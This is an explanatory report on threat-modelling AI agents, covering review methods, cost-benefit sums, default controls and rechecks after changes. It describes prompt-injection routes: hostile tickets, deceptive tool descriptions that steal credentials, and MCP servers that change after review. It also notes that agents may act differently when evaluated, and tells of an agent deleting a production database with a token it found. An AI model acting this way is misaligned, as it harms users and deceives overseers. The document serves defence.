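The strongest results come from a tool that combines a language model with conventional code analysis. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that is described as providing a forecast, but whose code also reads a credentials file and sends it to an outsider. An AI reviewer that sees only the description will miss this. Earlier studies cited in the paper found mismatches between description and code in 10% to 13% of cases.

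ACaM analyzes each tool's code to determine what the tool can do, then traces how data could pass from one tool to another. It uses a language model to infer what the code is for, but the model's output can't override facts established by the code analysis. Santra and colleagues tested ACaM by planting attack routes in real agents. It scored 0.980 out of 1 at reconstructing those routes, compared with 0.903 for the best method that used only a language model and at most 0.342 for conventional analysis alone.

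They then ran ACaM on 43 unmodified agents and found 123 routes to running an attacker's code or exposing credentials. They confirmed all 123 by hand and built working attacks for ten of the more serious ones. A person could find far fewer routes in an afternoon, and ACaM's findings would greatly improve an inventory of what an agent can do.

However, ACaM can't inspect services that run on someone else's computers, so it probably couldn't have shown PocketOS's staff what their token allowed. Code also can't show how much harm the organisation will tolerate, or whether a tired employee will approve a payment without looking.

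Automation saves writing time, but people still have to check live permissions, set the tolerance, review the results and make the fixes. It should so lower the threshold for a full review, but by less than the time saved suggests. Many organisations could reasonably run a tool like ACaM on every agent whose code they have, even during a light review, and save the longer human analysis for agents that need it.

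### When a full review pays for itself

If none of the combined rule's four questions gets a yes, an organisation may still wonder whether a full review would be worth the money. It is worth the extra cost when

added cost of the review < yearly probability of an incident × loss × extra share of the loss averted.

The last term is the extra share of the expected loss that a full review would prevent compared with a light one. If a light review would prevent 40% of the loss and a full one 50%, the extra share is 10 percentage points.

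Suppose a full review takes three and a half more days than a light one, at $1,500 a day, which adds $5,250. The probability of a serious incident is 5% a year, and the full review would avert an extra 10 percentage points of the loss. If an incident would cost $400,000, the benefit is

0.05 × $400,000 × 0.10 = $2,000 a year.

The light review is enough if the organisation could tolerate a $400,000 loss. If an incident would cost $4 million, the benefit is $20,000, and the full review easily pays for itself. The full review breaks even at a loss of $1.05 million.

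The result can change with quite small differences in the inputs.

| Loss | Yearly probability | Extra share averted | Yearly benefit | Worth $5,250? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 5% | 10 points | $2,000 | No |
| $400,000 | 20% | 10 points | $8,000 | Yes |
| $4 million | 5% | 10 points | $20,000 | Yes |
| $4 million | 1% | 10 points | $4,000 | No |
| $4 million | 5% | 2 points | $4,000 | No |

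The extra share averted is the least certain number, because none of the studies measured it. A team could reasonably guess 2 percentage points or 20. The probability is also very uncertain for most agents. It makes sense to try low and high values for both, and to trust the answer only if it stays the same throughout.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of the fixes, and a review prevents nothing until someone makes them. If the full review recommended an extra $20,000 of work, the total added cost in the $4 million example would be $25,250, which is more than the first year's benefit. The work might still pay off if it protected the agent for several years.

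Automation affects both the added cost of a full review and how much it averts. If a tool cut the added cost to $1,500 and the review averted just as much, the break-even loss would fall from $1.05 million to $300,000. But if people accepted the tool's results without much checking, and the extra share averted fell to 3 percentage points, the break-even loss would be $1 million, almost the same as without the tool.

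The calculation shouldn't override a yes to any of the four questions. An average yearly loss means little to a company that a single incident would bankrupt, and the calculation may leave out harm to other people that the company won't have to pay for.

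## Lighter practices for small teams

A team without security staff can finish its review in an afternoon if all four answers under the combined rule are no. Suppose a five-person company sells inventory software to cafés. It gets about 60 support tickets a day, and anyone can send one by email or through a web form. The company wants an agent to read each new ticket, put it in one of six queues, such as billing or faults, and write an internal note for the employee who will answer it. The agent can't reply to customers, issue refunds, or close or delete tickets.

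### The half-hour review

The half hour starts once the company has its inventory. MAESTRO then divides the time into five steps.

| Minutes | Step | What the company writes down |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Context: what the agent does, who uses it, what data it handles, which rules apply and how critical it is | Sorts tickets for two support staff. Handles names, email addresses and anything customers type. Privacy law applies. If it fails, staff sort by hand |
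| 5–10 | Components: the parts in each of the seven layers | A rented language model, a short program on a cloud server, the ticket system and one access token |
| 10–15 | Trust boundaries: where data passes between zones | Customers' text comes in, ticket text goes to the model's supplier, and notes go to staff |
| 15–25 | Top threats: two or three for each layer | A rough list, from which the team keeps the five worst |
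| 25–30 | Quick fixes: for each serious threat, one control to prevent it and one to detect it | The fixes, each with an owner |

For each threat, the team records what happens, who could cause it and how, what harm would follow, and whether the severity is high, medium or low. A checklist of 27 common threats speeds this up, though covering them all in ten minutes leaves only about 22 seconds for each.

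MAESTRO suggests concentrating on the model, the agent's software, the infrastructure and the security controls. That makes sense for an agent with powerful tools, but the ticket sorter is most likely to do harm through the people who read its notes. The checklist puts overreliance on AI output under a different layer, so the company should read the whole list before choosing what to focus on.

The half-hour version ends once the team has named the fixes. In MAESTRO's lightweight analysis, which takes two to four hours, the team also checks that the fixes exist in the code and records the remaining risk. A small team should plan for half a day, including the inventory and some testing. MAESTRO's decision tree might require even more for this agent because members of the public write the tickets, but the combined rule allows a light review because the agent can do so little with them.

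### The one-page result

The company's finished threat model fits on a page. It starts with a sketch, in which ‖ marks a trust boundary:

- Customer → ‖ → ticket system → agent → queue and note → ‖ → employee
- Agent → ‖ → language model at another company → ‖ → agent

Below the sketch are the five threats. Ines runs support, Tomasz is the developer and Dina is the founder.

| What could go wrong | Fix | How someone would notice | Owner |
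|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket tricks the agent into writing "identity checked, refund approved" | Mark every note as unverified, and approve refunds only from the billing record | Compare ten notes with their tickets every Friday | Ines |
| An urgent ticket goes into a quiet queue | Have ordinary software flag words such as "outage" in every ticket | Open every queue each working day | Ines |
| The agent's token also lets it send replies or delete tickets | Give it an account that can only read tickets, choose queues and add notes | Try to reply to a test ticket from that account before launch, and set an alert for any later attempt | Tomasz |
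| Customers' card numbers go to the model's supplier | Remove likely card numbers before the text leaves | Send a test ticket with a fake card number and check the log | Dina |
| The agent's own note counts as a ticket update, which starts the agent again | Run it only on new tickets, with a limit of $20 a day | Send an alert at $10 | Tomasz |

The answers to the four questions are at the bottom with the evidence for each, along with the remaining risk and Dina's signature. The remaining risk is that a misleading note could still fool someone in a hurry. The last line reads "Look again on 1 June 2027, or before the agent gets any new permission, whichever comes first."

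Two of the "no" answers depend on details that the company could easily have overlooked. The first is the spending limit. Suppose each run costs 2 cents and the loop repeats every five seconds from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. The agent would run 46,080 times and cost $921.60. Dina had set the tolerance for financial loss at $500, so without a limit the agent would need a full review. With the limit of $20 per calendar day, the loop could cost at most $80 over the four days.

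The second is that the agent starts a new session for each ticket and can see only that ticket. It reads outsiders' text and changes state, but it can't reach other customers' data. If Tomasz later lets it search old tickets to write better notes, it will have all three Rule of Two properties. That would change the answer to the second question, even though it would feel like a minor improvement.

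### Two other short methods

GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* includes what it calls "maybe shortest possible" instructions. The team draws a diagram, marks the trust boundaries and the places where untrusted input enters, and imagines the worst an attacker could do. It then ranks the threats by likelihood and impact and gives each one a follow-up task with an owner and a due date.

GitLab warns against trying to list everything that could go wrong, because obscure threats distract from the likely and serious ones. It also warns against diagrams that are too simple. Two boxes joined by an arrow marked "talks to" may be accurate, but they won't help a team find many threats. GitLab also suggests asking whether someone could exploit the feature to get free resources, which is a useful question for agents. If the café company's agent replied to customers, for example, strangers could use it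 as a free chatbot at the company's expense.

At GitLab, an AI agent now drafts the threat model first. The people who built the feature correct the draft, and then security specialists review it. A company without specialists can copy the first two steps but not the third.

Mozilla's *Rapid Risk Assessment* takes about 30 minutes, and Mozilla considers it a failure if the first meeting runs past 60. The team spends one minute on names, 5 on how the service works, and 5 to 10 listing all the data the service can access. It then spends another 5 to 10 minutes asking what would happen if all that data became public, was wrong, or disappeared. The last 5 minutes are for recommendations.

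The person running the meeting cuts off any discussion of fixes that lasts more than about a minute. Mozilla also spends little time on likelihood, because people find it hard to assess and easily get sidetracked by hypotheticals. If the worst case has a high or maximum impact, Mozilla recommends a fuller threat model and a penetration test. Because the method sets existing controls aside, it could send more agents to a full review than the combined rule does. For example, the ticket sorter receives one ticket at a time, but the team would still have to imagine every ticket leaking to answer Mozilla's first question.

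Mozilla's impact scale doesn't suit a very small company. Coverage in the mainstream news counts as maximum impact, but the café company could lose every customer after a leak that no journalist reported. An incident that occupied all five employees for 30 hours would be medium impact if they counted as a small team and high if they counted as the whole company. The tolerance that Dina has already written down would work better. Mozilla also wants someone experienced at a team's first assessment, and a small company may not know anyone suitable.

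The three methods work well together. The café company could use GitLab's question about untrusted input to start the diagram, Mozilla's three questions to find the worst outcomes, and MAESTRO's checklist to catch anything the company missed.

### Default controls

In May 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to decide who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it (*Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI*, reprinted in New Business). At a five-person company, one person might do most of these jobs, but a second person should be able to stop the agent when the first is on holiday.

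More detailed interim advice from the NCSC followed on 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should model threats first and use the results to choose controls. The NCSC expects to replace the advice with formal guidance. *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes the interim advice as meant for small organisations as well as large ones.

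Most of the controls below also appear in the NCSC's advice. They are ranked by how much harm they prevent for the effort involved. The ranking is a judgement for a small team that uses ordinary business services, and the effort figures are rough estimates.

| Rank | Control | Effort | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read-only access | Minutes, if the service offers it | Leaks of anything the agent can read |
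| 2 | A separate account for the agent | Under an hour | Anything that account is allowed to do |
| 3 | Tested backups | Half a day, then an hour every few months | Leaks, and disruption while staff restore the data |
| 4 | A spending limit | Minutes | Harm that costs almost nothing to cause, such as one deletion |
| 5 | A way to stop the agent | An hour, including a practice run | Damage done before anyone reacts |
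| 6 | Approval before irreversible acts | An hour or two, then staff time every day | Bad requests that a tired person approves |
| 7 | Restricted network access | Half a day | Leaks through permitted destinations |
| 8 | Short-lived keys | Half a day or more | Misuse while a key still works |
| 9 | Logs | An hour, if the service already keeps them | Any harm at all, unless someone reads them in time |

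The order of these practices depends on what the agent can do. Backups come first if the agent can delete anything important, and matter much less if it can only read. If the agent has to make payments, approval moves up because read-only access isn't possible.

Approval becomes less reliable with use because people start approving requests without checking them. Checking 100 requests a day at two minutes each would take three hours and twenty minutes, which few people would keep up for long. MAESTRO suggests limiting the number of requests in a batch, setting a minimum review time for each one and checking a sample of approved decisions later. Reviewers can wait out a minimum time without reading the request, so asking for approval less often, and only for actions that nobody can undo, helps more. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer what will change and where anything will be sent, instead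 of only the name of a familiar service.

To stop an agent, a team has to end its task and cancel its token. OpenAI explains that ending the task may leave another service with a working token, and cancelling the token doesn't stop work already under way. According to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC says a team may also need to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. Tomasz could write down where to switch off the program and where to cancel its token, then have Ines try both. These steps wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database, which took nine seconds to delete, but they would stop a loop or a slow leak.

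The NCSC recommends blocking network connections by default and allowing only the ones the agent needs. The ticket sorter needs two, to the ticket system and to the model's supplier. Turner describes a four-level scale that runs from unrestricted access to no outside network, with the model on the organisation's own hardware. A small company that rents its model can't reach the strictest level, but allowing only two destinations removes most of the routes an attacker could use. The agent could still put stolen data in a ticket, because it is allowed to contact the ticket system.

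Short-lived keys rank low only because they can be hard to set up and some services don't offer them. They might well have helped PocketOS, whose agent used a token it found in an unrelated file. A small team can get part of the benefit in minutes by deleting keys it no longer uses.

The NCSC also suggests running a new agent only during office hours at first, and extending it to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. At the café company, somebody would then be around to notice the agent's first mistakes.

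The NCSC gives another reason not to rely on instructions alone. An agent can lose an instruction during a long task when its software shortens the conversation to make room for more.

### What a hosted platform takes on

Many small companies will rent an agent from a supplier instead of running their own. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2025) encourages small businesses to choose services where the supplier does most of the security work. A business that uses a hosted website service, for example, doesn't have to maintain a web server.

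OpenAI says the operator of a hosted agent platform is often responsible for securing the service and its infrastructure and for keeping customers' data separate. The customer still decides who may use the agent, what data and applications it can reach, what it may do there and when a person must approve. The platform must protect any customer credentials it stores, but the customer must limit what those credentials allow. The supplier can therefore meet all its responsibilities while the café company's agent deletes tickets because Tomasz gave its token too many permissions.

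The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) warns that gaps appear when a company and its supplier each assume the other is handling something. Logs are a likely example. The company should ask whether it gets useful logs without paying extra, how to reach the supplier in an emergency and whether that help costs money. The company should also try the off switch itself.

The agency's guide to AI for small businesses, written with New Zealand's cyber security centre and a small-business association, has a nine-line checklist. Several lines cover what data the supplier's tool collects, where the supplier stores it, who owns it and whether the supplier will train models on it. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends contract clauses on data protection, notice of breaches and guaranteed service times. The checklist is for cloud AI tools in general and doesn't cover what an agent may change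 or send, so the company still needs its inventory.

Even a good supplier can be breached. In August 2026, Beacon, whose customer database software serves more than 1,000 charities and other organisations, reported that an intruder had used stolen credentials to get into its systems. ICAEW notes that Beacon's website listed two security certifications and that the data was encrypted, though the intruder may have been able to decrypt it. Beacon told customers to assume that the intruder had copied everything they stored with it. Customers couldn't have fixed Beacon's security, but any records they had already deleted from the system and its backups would have been safe. The café company could delete tickets it no longer needs and ask how long the supplier keeps copies.

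### When a small team meets a trigger

Suppose the café company later wants its agent to look up accounts and answer customers directly. The agent would then have all three Rule of Two properties, and a light review would no longer be enough. A company that can't do a full review itself has four options.

**Removing a privilege** is usually the option that takes the least work. For example, the agent could draft replies for Ines to send. Checking 60 drafts at one minute each would take an hour a day, which may still be quicker than writing them.

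**A small team can hire an outside security specialist.** Three days would cost $4,500 at the illustrative rate of $1,500 a day used earlier. The company should give the specialist its inventory and one-page threat model, so the specialist can spend those days checking live permissions and tracing routes to serious harm. The contract should include a short return visit to test the fixes, because the specialist will have left before they are made.

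**Reusing a supplier's threat model.** OpenAI suggests asking suppliers for their threat models and past security audits. The company still has to check that the analysis fits its own setup. *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems* lists five boundaries to compare: those between the agent and its users, tools, data, outside services and the infrastructure it runs on. If the supplier assumed that every user logs in, for example, but the café company accepts email from anyone, the supplier's conclusions about stolen customer data wouldn't apply, and the company would have to redo that part of the analysis. The company should also keep in mind that the supplier has an interest in making the sale, and check the analysis's date and the product version it covers.

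**A small team can decide not to deploy the agent.** The NCSC says an agent isn't ready if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. The café company could answer the most common account questions on a help page and let customers see their own invoices after logging in. Staff would still have to answer the unusual questions, but no agent would need access to every account.

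## When to repeat the review

The café company put an end date on its threat model because a decision that is right at launch can become wrong later. In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, for example, the organisation checks an agent's permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on that agent's output and trust its actions, and an attacker gains its broad access by compromising a minor tool.

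The combined rule would have required a full review of the procurement agent at launch. But even a careful review couldn't have covered the agents that came to depend on it later, and the procurement agent itself didn't change when that happened.

Permissions can also grow without anyone changing the agent. Leon describes a real case in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. For years Google told developers that they could safely put certain keys, such as those for Google Maps, in public web pages. If somebody later switched on Google's Gemini AI service in the same project, existing keys could gain access to it, including any files the project had uploaded there, and Google sent no warning. A company that had correctly listed its map key as harmless could then have an outdated list. Leon found 2,863 such keys on public websites. Google at first called the behaviour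 intended, then reclassified it as a bug and began restricting the exposed keys.

### Changes that reopen the decision

OpenAI advises reassessing an agent when it gains tools, data access, autonomy or an execution environment that could change its impact. The reassessment can start with a short recheck, in which the team updates the inventory and answers the combined rule's four questions for the agent as it will be after the change. This might take half an hour. If any answer is yes, the team does a full review, which can reuse the earlier diagrams and concentrate on the routes the change affects.

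| Change | A short recheck is enough if | It needs a full review if |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or write permission | The worst new outcome is within the tolerance | It completes the three Rule of Two properties or allows greater harm |
| New source of untrusted input | The agent has no private data, or can't change or send anything | The agent has both |
| Lasting memory | Each customer's notes stay separate | An outsider's text can affect later work that has more access |
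| Less human approval | The agent can do little harm without it | Approval was the reason for one of the "no" answers |
| New execution environment | The new limits are at least as tight | The agent can now reach live credentials or sensitive data |
| Another agent depends on its output | It passes on only fixed fields, and a false value could do little harm | It passes free text to an agent with more access |
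| Changed tool description | Only the wording is different | The tool has a new action or destination that could exceed the tolerance |
| New underlying model | Limits outside the model still hold | An earlier review relied on the old model's behaviour |

A new purpose can also be a reason to repeat the review, because it may bring new legal duties. For example, new duties would apply if the clinic's booking agent began ranking patients by urgency.

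Teams may underestimate the effect of removing human approval because the agent's tools stay the same. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) rates the worst consequences of threats to AI coding tools at six levels of autonomy. Insecure code goes no further than the code repository if a person reviews each change before deployment. Without that review, every threat in the assessment can reach the live system. These ratings are judgements based on a survey of the evidence, not measurements.

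A new model usually needs only a recheck, because the four questions depend on limits outside the model. The recheck should still include tests, since models differ a lot in how well they resist attacks, and a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. In the *INFUSE* (2026) benchmark, prompt injection succeeded 8.4% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% against a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. *ToolHazard* (2026) found that newer generations generally resisted attacks better than their predecessors, but DeepSeek-V3.2, which did best on ordinary tasks, was also the most vulnerable.

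*RADE* (2026) suggests a simple test for any update. The team runs the old and new versions on the same saved requests and calculates

behavioural drift = requests with a different type of outcome ÷ requests tested.

If the café company's agent put 6 of 200 old tickets in a different queue after a model change, the drift would be 3%. Ines could read those six tickets to see whether the new choices were better. The measure does not detect changes within one type of outcome, so an agent that still sends a reply but now quotes the wrong price would have a drift of zero. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring correctness separately and adding new test cases.

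### One agent, three changes

Suppose an online furniture shop with 12,000 customers launches an agent that summarises support tickets for its staff. The shop later allows the agent to look up customer records, and then to send replies.

| Change | What the agent may now do | Rule of Two properties | Worst result of a hostile ticket | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Summarise each ticket for an employee | A | A misleading summary | Light |
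| Customer records | Look up any customer's orders and address | A and B | An employee sees the wrong customer's details | Short recheck |
| Replies | Email the person who wrote the ticket | A, B and C | The attacker receives other customers' details | Full |

The last change might take one line of code, and it seems routine because support desks answer customers. A reviewer who looked only at the new permission could easily approve it. The danger comes from combining that permission with access that someone else may have approved months earlier. If each reply could carry 40 records and an attacker sent 20 tickets a day, the attacker could collect all 12,000 records in 15 days.

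The order of the changes doesn't matter. If the shop had allowed replies first, access to records would have completed the combination. The team therefore has to review the whole agent after each change. In the second review, it should also check that the summary page doesn't load images from outside addresses, because loading them would already give the data a way out.

As with the support assistant, the shop could avoid the full review by having an employee send each reply, or by giving the agent access only to the logged-in customer's record.

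### Noticing a change

A team needs to notice when an agent has changed so that it can repeat the review. A versioned list of permissions helps, because the team can compare the current list with the one it last approved. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard format that records an agent's owner, model, tools, credentials, memory, approval steps and logging. Software compares the lists before each release. The team could hold back any release that adds access or removes a control until the owner has rechecked the agent.

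Dutta and Moharir planted 33 changes, including new tools, wider permissions and missing approval steps, in the lists for 13 open-source agents. The comparison found all 33. The test was easy because each change altered a field that the software compares. They acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations.

*Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) gives an example of how a declaration could become inaccurate. A platform gives its agents narrow permissions for each task. Several releases later, a coding agent working from an outdated copy of the code adds a connector and reuses a convenient token that gives access to the whole workspace. A list of tools would show the new connector but not the token's broad access, so the comparison should use the permissions reported by the issuing service where possible. The Australian Signals Directorate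 also recommends regularly comparing the register of agents with the agents that are running, and refusing any key that isn't on the register.

Each agent needs a named owner who decides whether a change can go ahead. Anyone who connects another agent to it should tell that owner, or the procurement scenario could happen again. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes recording these dependencies in the inventory, so that suspending one agent also affects the agents that rely on it.

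An expiry date covers changes that no comparison detects, such as Google's change to its keys. It also prevents teams from checking only the tools that have caused trouble before. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), an 89-day study of a public tool registry, found that choosing what to recheck based on past changes missed other changes, and recommends periodic sweeps as well. Three months is a reasonable period for an agent that needed a full review, and a year for one that needed a light review, though no study has tested these intervals.

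If nobody renews the approval, the agent should automatically lose its riskiest permissions. For example, the furniture shop's agent could go back to drafting replies. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted, so the team may have to cancel permissions at the service that issued them.

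### Updates to other people's tools

Many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to programs called servers, which other people often write and update. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined 8,900 MCP servers that had published more than one version. About 51% had changed their description, software packages or web addresses, and 41% had made such a change without changing any identifier. Many of these changes were only rewritten descriptions, but 370 servers had moved their web address to a different host while keeping the same name. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

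In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) examined 39 server packages and found 580 changes to tools' inputs that left every old request working. Developers normally consider such changes safe. Of these, 412 allowed some new input, and at least 76 affected something important, such as where the tool sends data. One tool that runs commands began letting the agent choose which shell to run them in. Ameur and colleagues could determine how six of eight agent products and scanners handled such changes, and none of the six asked for approval again.

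They also counted how often different rules would have asked for a new approval of an existing tool.

| Ask for approval again when | Requests | Compatible changes that widened inputs and got through |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the tool's definition changes | 2,004 | 0 |
| Its permitted inputs change | 1,197 | 0 |
| Old requests might stop working | 617 | 412 |
| The change might permit new inputs | 645 | 0 |

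The last rule adds only 28 requests and catches far more than the usual compatibility check. However, it ignores descriptions, which the model reads. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes a server that passes a security review and then replaces its descriptions with hostile ones. A small team with few tools could ask about every change. To limit the number of requests, it could stay on approved versions and review updates once a month, handling urgent security fixes sooner.

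Remote tools are harder to control because their operators can change them at any time. *ProbeID* (2026) found seven tools whose responses changed while the recorded server versions stayed the same. At least one reported current conditions, so its responses were supposed to change. But an unchanged version number doesn't guarantee that a tool behaves as it did when the team approved it, so the team still needs to limit the agent's credentials.

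### Checks in the release pipeline

*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes TITO, a tool that scans each proposed code change before it becomes part of the program. TITO posts the threats it finds next to the change and can block the change if a threat is critical. On a sample agent with five tools, the scan took about three seconds and found nine threats, including a route from a user's message through the model to unrestricted shell commands.

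Leath created TITO and Huang created the MAESTRO framework it uses, so both have an interest in TITO's success. They report that developers who see these results add more safeguards, but they give no figures for this or for how many dangerous changes TITO misses. TITO focuses on the bottom three of MAESTRO's seven layers, which are the model, the data and the agent's software. It wouldn't detect an administrator widening a token's permissions on a settings page, because that doesn't change the code.

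Alert fatigue is a serious problem for continuous checks. Leath and Huang say every agent with tool access has critical findings, so a rule that blocked any change with critical findings would block every change to these agents. TITO can compare the threats before and after a change and show only the new ones. This makes the results much easier to read, but old threats could remain unfixed because nobody sees them any more, so the periodic review should include them.

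A blocking check also has to be right most of the time. Kraishan checked 42 of a scanner's findings of each type by hand. For software dependencies without a fixed version, 39 were correct, but for command injection, only seven were. Kraishan recommends blocking releases only on the reliable types and confirming the others with further analysis before a person sees them. For most teams, the permission comparison is probably the best check to block on, since someone can verify a new write permission in minutes.

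### Widening access in stages

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends using continuous evaluation to decide when to give an agent more access and when to take it away. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes two ways to collect evidence. In a shadow release, the new version handles real requests but its actions don't take effect. In a canary release, it handles a small share of the work. Before the release, the team sets the conditions for continuing or rolling back, with stricter conditions for high-impact tools than for read-only assistants.

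*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested a staged process on upgrades to agents that control robots. Initial screening rejected 18 of 24 faulty versions and accepted all 18 good ones. The complete process added a sandbox, a shadow release, monitoring and rollback, and it kept every unsafe version out of use in a test over six rounds of upgrades. A team that stops at the initial screening will probably miss some faults.

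The furniture shop could begin by having the agent draft replies about delivery times for employees to check. If employees find no serious errors in *n* independent cases, the true rate of serious errors is probably below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 drafts without a serious error, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about two serious errors a week at 100 replies a day. The shop can decide whether it would tolerate that many before letting the agent send this type of reply on its own.

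The calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because there may have been none during the trial. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Good behaviour in the trial is therefore weaker evidence than a limit that holds when someone tries to break it. Before the agent starts sending replies, the shop should use test tickets to try to make it open another customer's record, and confirm that the database blocks the request. The shop should also keep the previous permissions ready so the owner can return the agent to drafting within minutes.
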